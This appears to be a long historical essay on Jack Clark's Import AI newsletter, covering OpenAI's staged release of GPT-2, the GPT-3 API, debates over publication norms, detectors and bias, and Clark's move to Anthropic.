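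The following year, the AI Index (2019) adopted the argument about factories and engines, without the metaphor. It tracked how long it took to train an image classifier on public cloud services, and described this as a measure of the maturity of AI development infrastructure. Clark had used almost the same reasoning in Issue 135. He was on the Index's committee and may have suggested it, but other people were following training-time records too. In November 2017, for example, The Next Web's *Facebook’s nerds bested by Japan’s in the race to train AI* (2017) had reported training runs of 32 and then 15 minutes within a week of each other.

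The Index improved on Clark's items by measuring training time on public clouds. A record set on 2,048 of Tencent's chips shows only what Tencent could do. Anyone can rent machines on a public cloud, so a fall in training time there means that training has become easier for outsiders too.

### From measurements to a forecast

Clark still often starts with a number. *The Mind at the Frontier* (2026), a reader's essay on 50 issues of the newsletter, describes an item in Issue 450 about research on automated cyberattacks. The average number of steps an AI system could complete in a realistic attack rose from 1.7 in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026, and the best attempt completed 22 of 32. Newer models have since gone well beyond this. The essay finds it striking that Clark reported the figures "without editorial alarm". Unlike training time, these figures directly measure what a system can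 do, on a task that a government would want to know about.

In a 2026 essay, Clark reportedly estimated a 60% chance, approximately, that AI systems will be doing AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. He had seen an early form of this in 2018, when Issue 106 covered Google software that designed networks for mobile phones. He wrote that researchers were beginning to trade their own time for computing time, and that more and more computers would design AI systems "autonomously". He gave no date or probability for this, so nobody could have shown him to be wrong. The later forecast has both, though it still leaves about a 40% chance that the event won't happen by then.

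## GPT-2 and the decision to withhold a language model, 2019

In Issue 132, on 4 February 2019, Clark worried that researchers were coming to depend on models that only a few companies could afford to train. On 14 February, his employer announced such a model, GPT-2, and declined to release the full version.

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts. It learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To avoid junk, the researchers used only pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three points from other users. OpenAI called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times as many parameters and more than ten times as much training data.

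### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 could continue a piece of text for a page or more in the same style. In OpenAI's best-known example, a person wrote the first two sentences of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 wrote the rest, including quotations from an invented biologist, but it gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI acknowledged such errors, including fires that burned under water, as well as repetition and abrupt changes of subject. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects.

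GPT-2 could also attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article. People on the internet write this abbreviation, for "too long; didn't read", before a short version of something. GPT-2 had seen many pages where a summary followed those letters, so predicting the next words meant trying to write one. Researchers call this "zero-shot" performance, because the model gets no training on the task itself. GPT-2's summaries, translations and answers to questions were far worse than those of specialized systems, but on tests closer to plain prediction it set records:

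| Test | Task | Previous record | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 63.7% | 70.7% | over 92% |
| LAMBADA | Guess the last word of a passage | 59.2% | 63.2% | over 95% |
| Children's Book Test | Fill in a missing common noun | 85.7% | 93.3% | 96% |

The improvement on LAMBADA looks much larger when measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct word. The previous best was 99, and GPT-2 scored 8.6.

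### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI released a paper, the code for producing text and a small, 124-million-parameter version of the model (first reported as 117 million). It withheld the full model, the training code and the collection of web pages. Clark was one of seven people who signed the announcement.

OpenAI feared that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam, and phishing. As in the 2018 report on malicious use, the concern was that software would make deception cheaper. In a footnote, OpenAI suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misusing such systems, as some had proposed for deepfakes. Clark had praised a bill of that kind three days earlier, in Issue 133.

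The seven called the decision an experiment, said they were not sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. They hoped to limit the number of organizations that did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss norms for which results, code and models researchers should make public. They promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. They also asked governments to track what AI systems could do and how they were affecting society.

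### A few lines in Issue 134

Clark sent out Issue 134 of *Import AI* four days after the announcement. He opened with small underwater robots that could make ocean monitoring cheaper, then turned to a robot that had learned to catch a ball in a cup. He discussed GPT-2 after the guest column, in the OpenAI news section just before the story.

The first sentence was almost identical to the opening of OpenAI's announcement. In a second short paragraph, Clark mentioned a discussion of "the policy implications of releasing increasingly larger AI models" and said that the release had started a robust debate about publication norms and how to deal with the media. He never said that OpenAI had withheld the model, so readers who had missed the news would not have learned what caused the debate.

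Clark also wrote that he had just spent three or four days caught up in the argument on Twitter, longer than he had over anything he wrote as a journalist. He said the experience had made him more sympathetic to articles about how heavy Twitter use affects mental health.

Earlier in the same issue, Clark had covered a collection of synthetic speech that Google was giving researchers to help them build detectors for fake audio. He wrote that it seemed valuable for companies to discuss the "potential second-order effects" of their own technologies. OpenAI had just done this, and Clark had helped write the discussion, but he gave his readers only a link to it. As with Dota 2, he probably wanted to avoid using the newsletter to defend his employer. But this time he had helped make a disputed decision, and his readers would have been interested in his reasons.

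### The objections

Many of the people arguing with Clark that week thought GPT-2 was nothing special. In a blog post called "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues", Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that GPT-2 was good mainstream research, the kind dozens of other laboratories might have produced within a month or two. If so, OpenAI could achieve little by withholding it.

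OpenAI's description of GPT-2 as a scale-up supports Lipton's view that the method was not original. But an unoriginal method can still produce a tool that people misuse, and the tool may be more worrying if anyone with enough computers can copy it. Lipton's argument is stronger as a reason to doubt that withholding GPT-2 was useful than as a reason to think the model was harmless.

Other critics saw a bid for publicity. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, and The Guardian ran a headline saying the system might be too dangerous to release. OpenAI's announcement was more tentative, but most people read only the headlines. Nobody outside the company could check the alarming claims, because the small model wrote much worse than the full one. Clark had run OpenAI's communications until recently, which probably added to the suspicion. None of this proves that OpenAI cared more about publicity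 than caution.

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, told Clark on Twitter that OpenAI was doing the opposite of being open, spreading fear and making research harder to reproduce. The harm to research was serious, because academics could not study the full model's prejudices or work out how to detect its writing without access to it.

Announcing a model can also help imitators even when the company withholds it, because they learn that the method works. Clark made this point in *Import AI 377* in 2024 about VALL-E 2, a Microsoft system that could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Microsoft had no plans to release it, but Clark expected someone else to build the same thing soon, since a technology sometimes spreads simply because somebody has shown it is possible. By that reasoning, OpenAI could have slowed imitators more by saying nothing about GPT-2,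 but then there would have been no public discussion of the risks.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, agreed with OpenAI about the danger. He told The Verge that people now had the technology to fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would drown out everyone else and be impossible to filter. He compared the problem to "zero-day" software flaws, which attackers can exploit before anyone has fixed them. The comparison supports a delay only if defenders can use the time. Websites could at least work on detecting generated text and spotting groups of fake accounts.

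Most of OpenAI's replies to its critics were already in the announcement, where it admitted that others could copy the model and argued that AI researchers could learn from long-running debates about responsible publication in biotechnology and computer security. It later answered the complaint about access by sharing the larger models with selected researchers and publishing large samples of the models' output.

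### Licences and the value of reproducing results

Over the next month, Clark twice wrote about alternatives to complete openness, without mentioning GPT-2 either time. In Issue 135, he covered Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which developers could attach to their software to forbid uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. RAIL has one licence for source code and another for end users. Its creators included AI researchers, a patent attorney, and Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, who had co-written an essay calling for peer reviewers to consider the harmful effects of computing research.

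Clark thought such a licence would give developers slight control over their work but would not stop malicious people, who would ignore it. He was right, so a licence could have done little about the spammers and forgers OpenAI was worried about. A licence is more useful against a company or public agency that has lawyers and wants to avoid being sued. Such an organization might well sell surveillance software, which is legal in most places. RAIL therefore suited different harms from those on OpenAI's list. Unlike withholding, it also let other researchers use the work.

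In Issue 137, in March, Clark covered a blog post by John Langford, a Microsoft researcher, about whether conferences should require authors to submit their code. Langford wrote that reproducibility was "a value but not an absolute value". He thought AlphaGo Zero, for example, was worth publishing even though other people could not easily reproduce it. He saw no evidence that a compulsory rule was necessary, because sceptical reviewers could weigh reproducibility against a paper's other merits. He wanted conferences to experiment with optional measures, such as letting reviewers see the code. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, was already trying something similar that year.

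Clark presented this as part of a debate about misuse. He wrote that some researchers, such as Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, thought authors might sometimes need to hold back details to prevent abuse. Clark called balancing reproducibility against preventing harm one of the main challenges in AI research. But Langford's example doesn't involve harm. Few people could reproduce AlphaGo Zero because few had the computers, and a Go program is not dangerous. Langford's argument does help OpenAI in one way, because it implies that a paper can be worth publishing without the model, but it doesn't establish that a laboratory should withhold a model it could easily release.

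### Other laboratories follow, in part

In early May, OpenAI released a medium-sized version of GPT-2 and called its approach "staged release". It would publish larger versions over time, and watch how people used each one before deciding on the next. It also shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security.

| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
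| February | 124 million | The paper and the code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the experience, and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

In deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others would reproduce it, and whether there were signs of misuse. It thought the medium model was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one. It also believed many other organizations could already train something as good as the medium model, so withholding it would achieve little.

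Clark had no item on this release in May, but he did report on what others were doing with GPT-2. In Issue 144, at the end of April, he recommended AI Dungeon, an online adventure game in which GPT-2 wrote the scenes. Two weeks later, in Issue 146, he covered the startup Hugging Face, which had published code for a chatbot based on GPT-2 but held back a larger version. The company feared that people would use it for spam or for "mass catfishing and identity fraud", and said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. Clark labelled this "Ethics in action" and was pleased to see another company accept the argument he had helped to make.

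Issue 146 also covered a workshop where researchers designed deliberately harmful systems to find out how people might misuse their work. Clark cited GPT-2 as an example of why it was useful to imagine harms in advance, and offered to help organize an "AI for Bad" conference.

At the end of May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence introduced Grover, a language model that wrote fake news articles. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that strong text generators should be published because defenders need them. The best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself, which was right 92% of the time when adapted to tell real articles from generated ones.

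A generator can detect its own text because of how it writes. During training, a language model predicts each next word from text written by people. When it generates text, it continues from its own earlier words, and small oddities accumulate. To limit this, programmers usually stop the model from choosing very unlikely words, but people occasionally use such words, so their absence suggests that a machine wrote the text. Zellers and colleagues found that both effects leave traces that a similar model can learn to detect.

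The Grover team argued most directly for releasing generators, but it published only the smaller versions of its model. It gave the largest and best version only to researchers who applied for it, more than 30 teams. *Why We Released Grover*, the team's account in The Gradient, says that OpenAI's experiment was part of the inspiration. Clark did not cover Grover in the three issues that followed.

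In Issue 150, in June, Clark wrote about a program that let users change what a person said in a video by editing the transcript. In tests, about 2,900 people judged the altered videos to be real about 60% of the time, compared with 82% for unaltered ones. The researchers, from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere, discussed the risk of slander in their paper and said that such videos should be clearly presented as synthetic. Clark called this a healthy first step towards new publication norms.

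Clark was more critical of a team in Israel that August. In *Import AI 161*, he described FSGAN, a program that could swap the faces of any two people without first training on pictures of them. Its creators thought they had to publish such technology so that others would develop ways to detect it and lawmakers would be compelled to act. Clark agreed about detection but doubted that publication could change any policy unless the researchers also talked to policymakers, who would otherwise just be surprised.

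This is the clearest standard for publication that Clark set out in the newsletter that year. OpenAI met it, since Clark himself had testified to Congress about synthetic media in June, but a small university group with no policy staff would find it hard to meet. Clark had been more relaxed two weeks earlier, in Issue 159, when an independent programmer released software for cloning voices from a few seconds of audio. He thought the voices were still unconvincing, expected other people to improve on them, and linked to the code.

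### What OpenAI and its partners found

Issue 161 also had a short notice of OpenAI's August release in its OpenAI section. The notice mentioned *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report by Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Clark and colleagues, but none of its findings.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's writing by showing people news articles and asking whether they were credible. OpenAI reported that in one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. But a person had generated many samples and chosen some of the better ones, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. A program posting articles that nobody had checked would presumably have done worse.

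The researchers also tested whether software could detect text written by GPT-2. Detectors were right about 90% to 95% of the time, and less often when GPT-2 had been trained further on a particular kind of text. OpenAI thought a practical system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The difference matters because people still write most of the text online. If a website receives a million genuine comments a day and its detector misjudges 5% of them, it will wrongly label 50,000 as machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the number falls to 1,000. OpenAI concluded that websites would also have to use human judgement and information about where a text came from.

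By then more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. None of them had published a model as big as the full GPT-2. OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Two days after the August release, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, OpenGPT-2, to show that anyone could do it. Clark did not mention OpenGPT-2 in Issue 161, which came out four days later.

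OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. In new tests at Cornell, people gave its writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the medium one. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI was more willing to release it. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and Marxists.

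OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. It had seen some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, but no working examples. This could mean that staged release had worked, that criminals had hidden what they were doing, or that the danger had been smaller than OpenAI feared. The last explanation is the most likely. People had been able to download the 774-million-parameter model, which was almost as convincing as the full model, since August, and OpenGPT-2 had been available for nearly as long. If criminals had badly wanted such a tool, some sign of it would probably have turned up. At the time, people who wanted to mislead the public could do so more easily by writing the lies themselves.

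The value of the delay also depends on how people used the nine months. They tested readers' reactions, built detectors and drew up an agreement for sharing models, and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, began working with OpenAI on publication norms. This work was useful, but researchers could have done much of it sooner with access to the model.

### Clark's verdict in 2024

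Clark first gave his readers his own view at length after he had left OpenAI, devoting much of Issue 375, in early June 2024, to GPT-2. He admitted that the decision to withhold the model had been extremely unpopular. As he remembered it, people had seen it as a strange way of marketing "a trinket", an insult to academic custom, or the work of young people who didn't understand the world they were making claims about.

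Clark thought OpenAI had been right about what people would do with language models. Every use it listed had come about, both good ones, such as writing assistants, and malicious ones. But most of them came years later, with much better models, and had done less damage than he had expected. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use so far, which was mass-producing poor writing to make money from advertising and the like.

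Clark blamed the bad timing partly on a failure of imagination. He and his colleagues had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but very few organizations have OpenAI's skills and money. Ordinary people began to misuse the technology on a large scale when products such as ChatGPT made it easy to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had offered so little evidence for its warnings. It had tested fake news articles on readers, which helped, but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

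He now suspected that holding back GPT-2 had led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He cited Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce. His explanation fits OpenGPT-2 well but Grover less well, since Grover's creators wanted to detect fake news and said that OpenAI's caution had partly inspired their own. Companies would also have trained larger language models whatever OpenAI did, because the larger ones worked better.

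His argument about cost is stronger. Clark cited an outside estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and put the cost in 2024 at $250. He doubled both figures to be cautious, but the fall over five years is 200-fold either way. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at $20. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper this quickly.

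That is a good reason to doubt any plan to restrict a particular model permanently, but OpenAI had no such plan in 2019. It had asked for time to discuss the issue and said from the start that others would catch up. In 2024, Clark judged the decision by a harsher standard than the one he had signed on to at the time.

In 2024, Clark was very worried that people were again predicting from new models what larger ones would do, and using those predictions to justify strict laws. He included himself among those making confident predictions. He argued that a person can be right that a danger is coming but badly wrong about when it will arrive and how serious it will be. A law based on such a prediction may then do harm in the present. Governments seldom give up powers once they have them, so he thought it was safer to support a few measures that would be useful however the technology developed.

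For this reason, he had come to disagree with proposals to require a licence to develop AI, restrict the release of large open models, or pause AI development worldwide. He cited the American nuclear regulator, which he thought had discouraged the building of reactors, as a warning about creating new agencies. In 2019 he had been more willing to give regulators power. In May of that year, van der Merwe's column in Issue 147 covered a paper in which Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments license private regulators and make AI companies pay those regulators to supervise them. By 2024, a strict licensing law would have applied to Clark's own company, Anthropic, although large companies can often cope with such laws better than their smaller rivals.

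Despite his doubts, Clark still thought governments should monitor AI and measure its progress, a proposal he had forgotten was in the GPT-2 announcement. He argued that most disagreements about AI policy come down to different assumptions about how fast particular abilities will improve, so better measurements would help whoever turned out to be right.

Clark wrote that governments might need to take "significant regulatory actions" if models continued to improve as he expected, but he was not sure that anyone had properly worked out how much these would limit freedom. Two weeks later, in Issue 377, he congratulated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for stating plainly that it wanted governments to shut down development of the most advanced AI, and said he would try to state his own position just as bluntly.

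## GPT-3 and Clark's last year at OpenAI, 2020

On 28 May 2020, less than seven months after releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which described the language model GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it. Clark was one of the paper's 31 authors.

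GPT-3's design was close to GPT-2's. OpenAI had mainly made the network bigger and trained it on more text. Training took about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had needed in 2017. Even that was far less than it would have been if computation had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported in 2018.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, people who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually had to train it further, often on thousands of examples. GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without this training, but mostly did them badly. With GPT-3, users could instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text the model continues.

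Suppose the user wants the French for "cheese". The prompt begins with an instruction to translate English into French, followed by a short list that pairs "sea otter" with "loutre de mer" and "peppermint" with "menthe poivrée". The last line has "cheese" and a blank. GPT-3 only predicts what text comes next, but the most likely continuation of this list is "fromage". The network's stored numbers don't change, so the examples have no effect on the next prompt.

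The paper calls this few-shot learning but leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or only recognizes one from its training. It probably recognizes French translation, since the web is full of French.

On LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with examples in the prompt, compared with GPT-2's 63.2%. It also got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. The next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. This was awkward for anyone trying to anticipate risks, because the smaller model's scores gave little indication of how well the larger one would do.

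OpenAI also tested whether readers could spot machine-written news. For each version of the model, about 80 people in the United States read articles of around 200 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. A program selected the machine-written articles, so nobody could pick the best ones, as somebody had for the Cornell test of GPT-2. Readers were right about the largest model's articles 52% of the time, and guessing would have given about 50%. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately poor model, so they were paying attention. When GPT-3's articles were about 500 words long, readers were again right 52% of the time. On fake news, at least, this was much better evidence than OpenAI had offered about GPT-2.

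### Access for customers

On 11 June, OpenAI announced an API through which customers could send text to GPT-3 and get a continuation back, according to a tweet reproduced by AIhub. It did not release the model for download. Users could choose among four sizes of model but could not train any of them further. Dynamically Typed, another AI newsletter, reported that the first customers included Casetext, which used the technology for legal research, and Quizlet, which used it to make study materials.

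Releasing GPT-3 through an API gave OpenAI more control than the staged release of GPT-2 had. OpenAI could not take back a version of GPT-2 once it was published, but it could cut off an API customer at any time and charge for every use. Because the API protected both the public and the company's income, it is hard to say how much each mattered in the decision.

Clark's *Import AI 201* (2020) came out five days after the announcement and had no item on the API. One item covered advice on training large language models that the startup Hugging Face had published, based on OpenAI research. Clark recalled that neural networks' success at ImageNet in 2012 had led to a wave of computer vision applications, and wondered whether the same was beginning to happen with language. He did not mention that OpenAI had just begun offering such a language product to businesses.

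### Anandkumar's criticism

Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia, who in 2019 had accused OpenAI of spreading fear by withholding GPT-2, criticized the company again when it announced the API. She wrote on Twitter that GPT-2 had "produced shockingly racist and sexist paragraphs without any cherry picking". Clark took part in a public discussion with her afterwards. Dynamically Typed linked to the discussion but quoted only Anandkumar. It called her criticism valid and concluded that OpenAI had to fix such problems before it could responsibly offer the model beyond a few trusted partners.

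Clark could hardly have disputed her general point, because the GPT-3 paper supports it. GPT-3 learned from text written by people and reproduced their prejudices. Clark and his co-authors reported that the model associated 83% of 388 occupations more strongly with men than with women, and that it used words such as "terrorism" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions.

Others made similar complaints in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he shared the concern and that the company had limited access partly to review safety first. The company had also added a filter for toxic language, on by default, according to Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020). Axios also noted a hint in the GPT-3 paper that larger models might be less prone to bias.

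In September the Allen Institute for AI published a study of racist, sexist and otherwise toxic text from language models. Its researchers had focused on GPT-2, but they told Fortune that the findings applied to nearly every popular model (Vanian, 2020). A filter helps with toxic text because insults are usually recognizable. It helps much less when a model repeatedly describes doctors as men, because each sentence looks harmless by itself.

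### GPT-3 as a yardstick

GPT-3 comes up in at least six of the nine issues from *Import AI 211*, in late August, to *Import AI 219*, in October. Clark had given GPT-2 only a brief notice in the newsletter's OpenAI section in February 2019, but by September 2020 he was writing about GPT-3 in the main part, mostly reporting what other researchers had done with it or in response to it.

In Issue 214, Clark covered a new test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. Researchers at Berkeley and three other universities had written it because existing tests were becoming too easy for language models.

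| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, built for answering questions | 38.5% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 25.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% |
| T5, a Google language model | 24.8% |

Clark summed this up as "Quite smart for a machine, quite dumb for a human", which describes the scores fairly and is more restrained than the headline, where he said language models had "broken our benchmarks". GPT-3 was weakest at subjects that involve calculation. Clark did not comment on a more surprising result he listed in the table, that the smaller GPT-3 did barely better than chance. Nearly all of the ability had therefore appeared somewhere between 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

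He did not remind readers in this item that he worked at OpenAI, or say that he was a co-author of the GPT-3 paper. He also did neither in Issue 215, where he called GPT-3 "honkingly large", though in the same issue he warned readers that he might be biased because he belonged to a working group on publication norms. Regular readers knew who employed him, but few would have remembered his name among the paper's 31 authors.

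### Which harms Clark named

Clark returned most often to bias and to the difficulty of controlling a model's output. In Issue 217 he reported that the software company Salesforce had adapted GeDi, a tool for steering language models away from harmful text, to work with GPT-3. He expected many more such tools. A week later he covered CrowS-Pairs, a set of about 1,500 sentence pairs for measuring stereotypes. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other makes a similar statement about an advantaged group. Researchers check which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. Clark passed on a warning from the dataset's creators that a good score would not prove a model unbiased.

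In Issue 212, Clark wrote about the concentration of power while covering Hivemind, software for training a large model on many volunteers' computers. He gave GPT-3 as an example of what multi-million-dollar training runs could produce, and wrote that infrastructure, and who has access to it, is "inherently political". He said some political power would go to the people who build the computers, and some to those who build things with them. He had worried about "big compute" before, but now used stronger language, and his concern applied to OpenAI as well as other organizations.

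Matthew van der Merwe wrote the main item on misuse of GPT-3, in his guest column in Issue 214. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had earlier trained GPT-2 on extremist writing. They found that GPT-3's few-shot learning made such training, which took several hours, unnecessary. When they pasted a few posts from a neo-Nazi forum into its prompt, GPT-3 wrote convincing conversations among the forum's members. Van der Merwe thought OpenAI could limit and monitor such use through the API, but he expected equally powerful models to be widely available before long.

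Clark did discuss the misuse of other systems. In Issue 213 he criticized the makers of Wav2Lip, a program that matches a filmed person's lips to any recording, for publishing it to encourage work on detection. He compared this to "releasing the poison" so that somebody would develop an antidote, and asked how much damage the poison might do first. The same argument supports OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 on its own computers, though he didn't make that connection.

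Clark never raises the possibility of people losing control of AI in his own items on GPT-3 in these issues. The GPT-3 paper does not raise it either, and its section on broader impacts deals with misuse, bias and energy use. The subject came up in an unsigned item in Issue 215 about the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that simple neural networks will reach general intelligence if people make them large enough and train them on enough varied data, without any further fundamental discovery. The writer found this plausible and wanted people to take the implications for safety seriously. Van der Merwe was almost certainly the writer, since the same part of the issue advertises jobs at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, "where I work".

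On 14 October OpenAI and Stanford University brought together researchers in fields from linguistics to cyber policy to discuss GPT-3. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Clark helped write the published account, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage et al., 2021). He did not include an item on the meeting in the following week's newsletter.

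### Rivals and imitators

In Issue 215 Clark covered a system from the University of Munich that beat GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, by 74.0 to 71.8. The system had 223 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3. The researchers used the same number of examples as OpenAI, 32 for each task, but trained their model on them instead of putting them in a prompt.

Clark thought large models were useful partly because they showed other people what was possible, which gave them a reason to look for cheaper methods. He also noted that the small system could do fewer things overall. Both points mattered to anyone hoping to control the technology, because a customer with one narrow task might not need GPT-3, while somebody who wanted its full range still had to go to OpenAI or spend millions of dollars.

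In December, Clark reported in *Import AI 226* (2020) that Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had released a Chinese language model with 2.6 billion parameters. He noted that it was on the scale of GPT-2 and not a copy of GPT-3, but he was struck that it had arrived only six months after the GPT-3 paper. He was also surprised that its makers had not studied its biases. He suggested that people in China worried less about AI because they had seen it arrive along with economic growth, an explanation he called "a rough cartoon".

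In Issue 212, van der Merwe quoted forecasters who gave a 50% chance that somebody would publish a language model with more than 100 billion parameters by mid-2022. BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face, released one with 176 billion in July 2022. Its licence forbade harmful uses, but Clark had doubted that such licences would stop malicious people.

### Surveillance in the year of the pandemic

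Issue 201 led with facial recognition. In one week in June 2020, IBM had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon had suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft had promised not to sell to American police until there was a federal law. Clark gave much of the credit to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that had found harmful biases in several companies' products. He then asked which less scrupulous companies would take over the business. He wrote that whenever he wondered whether people can control technology, the answer was usually some form of "well, those people can, but what about them?"

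The same issue gave the example of Joseph Redmon, who created the popular object-detection program YOLO but had given up computer vision research because he was worried about how people would use it. Other programmers released a fourth version without him, and then a disputed fifth. By Issue 211, the Chinese company Baidu had published a version too. Redmon's decision kept his own work out of surveillance systems, but it had no visible effect on the supply of such software. OpenAI was better placed to limit the spread of GPT-3, because YOLO's code was already public, while anyone imitating GPT-3 first had to pay for training.

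In October, in Issue 218, Clark reported that a city in Indiana wanted to use facial recognition to trace the contacts of people with COVID-19. He predicted that by 2025 people would look back and see that the pandemic had led to "the rapid development and deployment of surveillance technologies", though he admitted that one city was only slight evidence. He rarely dated his predictions in these years, but even with a date this one would be hard to verify, because companies were already selling such systems rapidly before the pandemic.

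He was more excited in Issue 211 about a simulated dogfight organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. He called the result "a genuinely big deal" and asked whether the air force was right to assume that people and machines together would fight better than machines alone. He also mentioned in the same item that the program had received information directly from the simulation, an objection he had left out when OpenAI's Dota bot won in 2017.

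In these issues Clark emphasized harms that had already begun or that he expected soon, such as biased software, surveillance, faked video and automated weapons. When he wrote about more powerful future systems, he usually discussed progress toward them. In Issue 211 he reported that Alex Irpan, who had doubted in 2017 that the Dota victory advanced the field, now thought human-level AI was closer than he had believed. In Issue 219 he covered Google software that cut the time for training a chip-design program from 8.6 hours to one. Google would use better chips to train better programs, which would design better chips, and Clark expected things to "accelerate rapidly from here". He did not say whether this was dangerous. Van der Merwe, not Clark, wrote about human extinction and a race to build general intelligence.

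### Google's papers, and Clark's departure

In December Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research on ethical AI, left the company after it asked her to retract a paper on the risks of very large language models. She said Google had fired her. In Issue 226 van der Merwe reported the news and argued that the field needs researchers who are free to criticize powerful companies but also close to the latest work, which those companies increasingly control. Clark had worked under the same tension during his four years at OpenAI.

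In a separate comment labelled "Jack's view", Clark wrote that he had read an early draft of the paper and thought more such work would be useful, given how significant these models seemed. He gave his employer's GPT-3 and Google's BERT as examples. He could not understand why Google had tried to suppress the paper, since the attempt had only brought it more readers.

He was much angrier in *Import AI 229* (2020), published on 28 December. Reuters had reported that Google's lawyers and public relations staff had been making research papers more positive. Clark, a former communications director, wrote in capitals that people aren't stupid, and called Google's attitude "absurd, patronizing, and ultimately corrosive" to scientific progress. He did not mention OpenAI, though a reader who knows what came next might look for a hint about it here.

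Clark did not mention leaving OpenAI either. The next day OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. It said that it supported Amodei and a handful of colleagues, who were planning a new project that would probably focus more on research and less on products.

On 4 January 2021, in the third item of *Import AI 230* (2021), Clark told his readers that he had left OpenAI "to work on something new with some colleagues". He gave no other reason and said it would be a while before he had much to say about the new work. He said he would keep studying how to assess AI systems, working on policy with several organizations, and writing the newsletter, which had "always been a personal project".

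When Tamkin and colleagues published their account of the GPT-3 meeting in February, Clark's affiliation was the AI Index. The new project became public as Anthropic in May 2021, and Clark was one of its founders.

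## How the newsletter wrote about safety research and catastrophe

Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which calls itself an AI safety company, but in Issue 1 he made fun of safety researchers with a joke about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and "Vingean Reflection". Leaving the term unexplained was part of the joke.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, observed that a writer can't create a convincing character much cleverer than himself. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program. A machine that designs a more intelligent successor faces a similar problem. It can't check in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs some general reason to trust the successor.

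MIRI's researchers looked for such a reason in mathematical logic and ran into an obstacle. Suppose the machine will build only a successor whose reasoning it can prove sound. A consistent logical system of the usual kind can't prove its own soundness, so the machine can't build a successor that reasons with the same system. Each generation would have to use a weaker logic than the last. Nobody in 2016 was close to building such a machine, which made the research easy to criticize.

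### Safety as ordinary engineering

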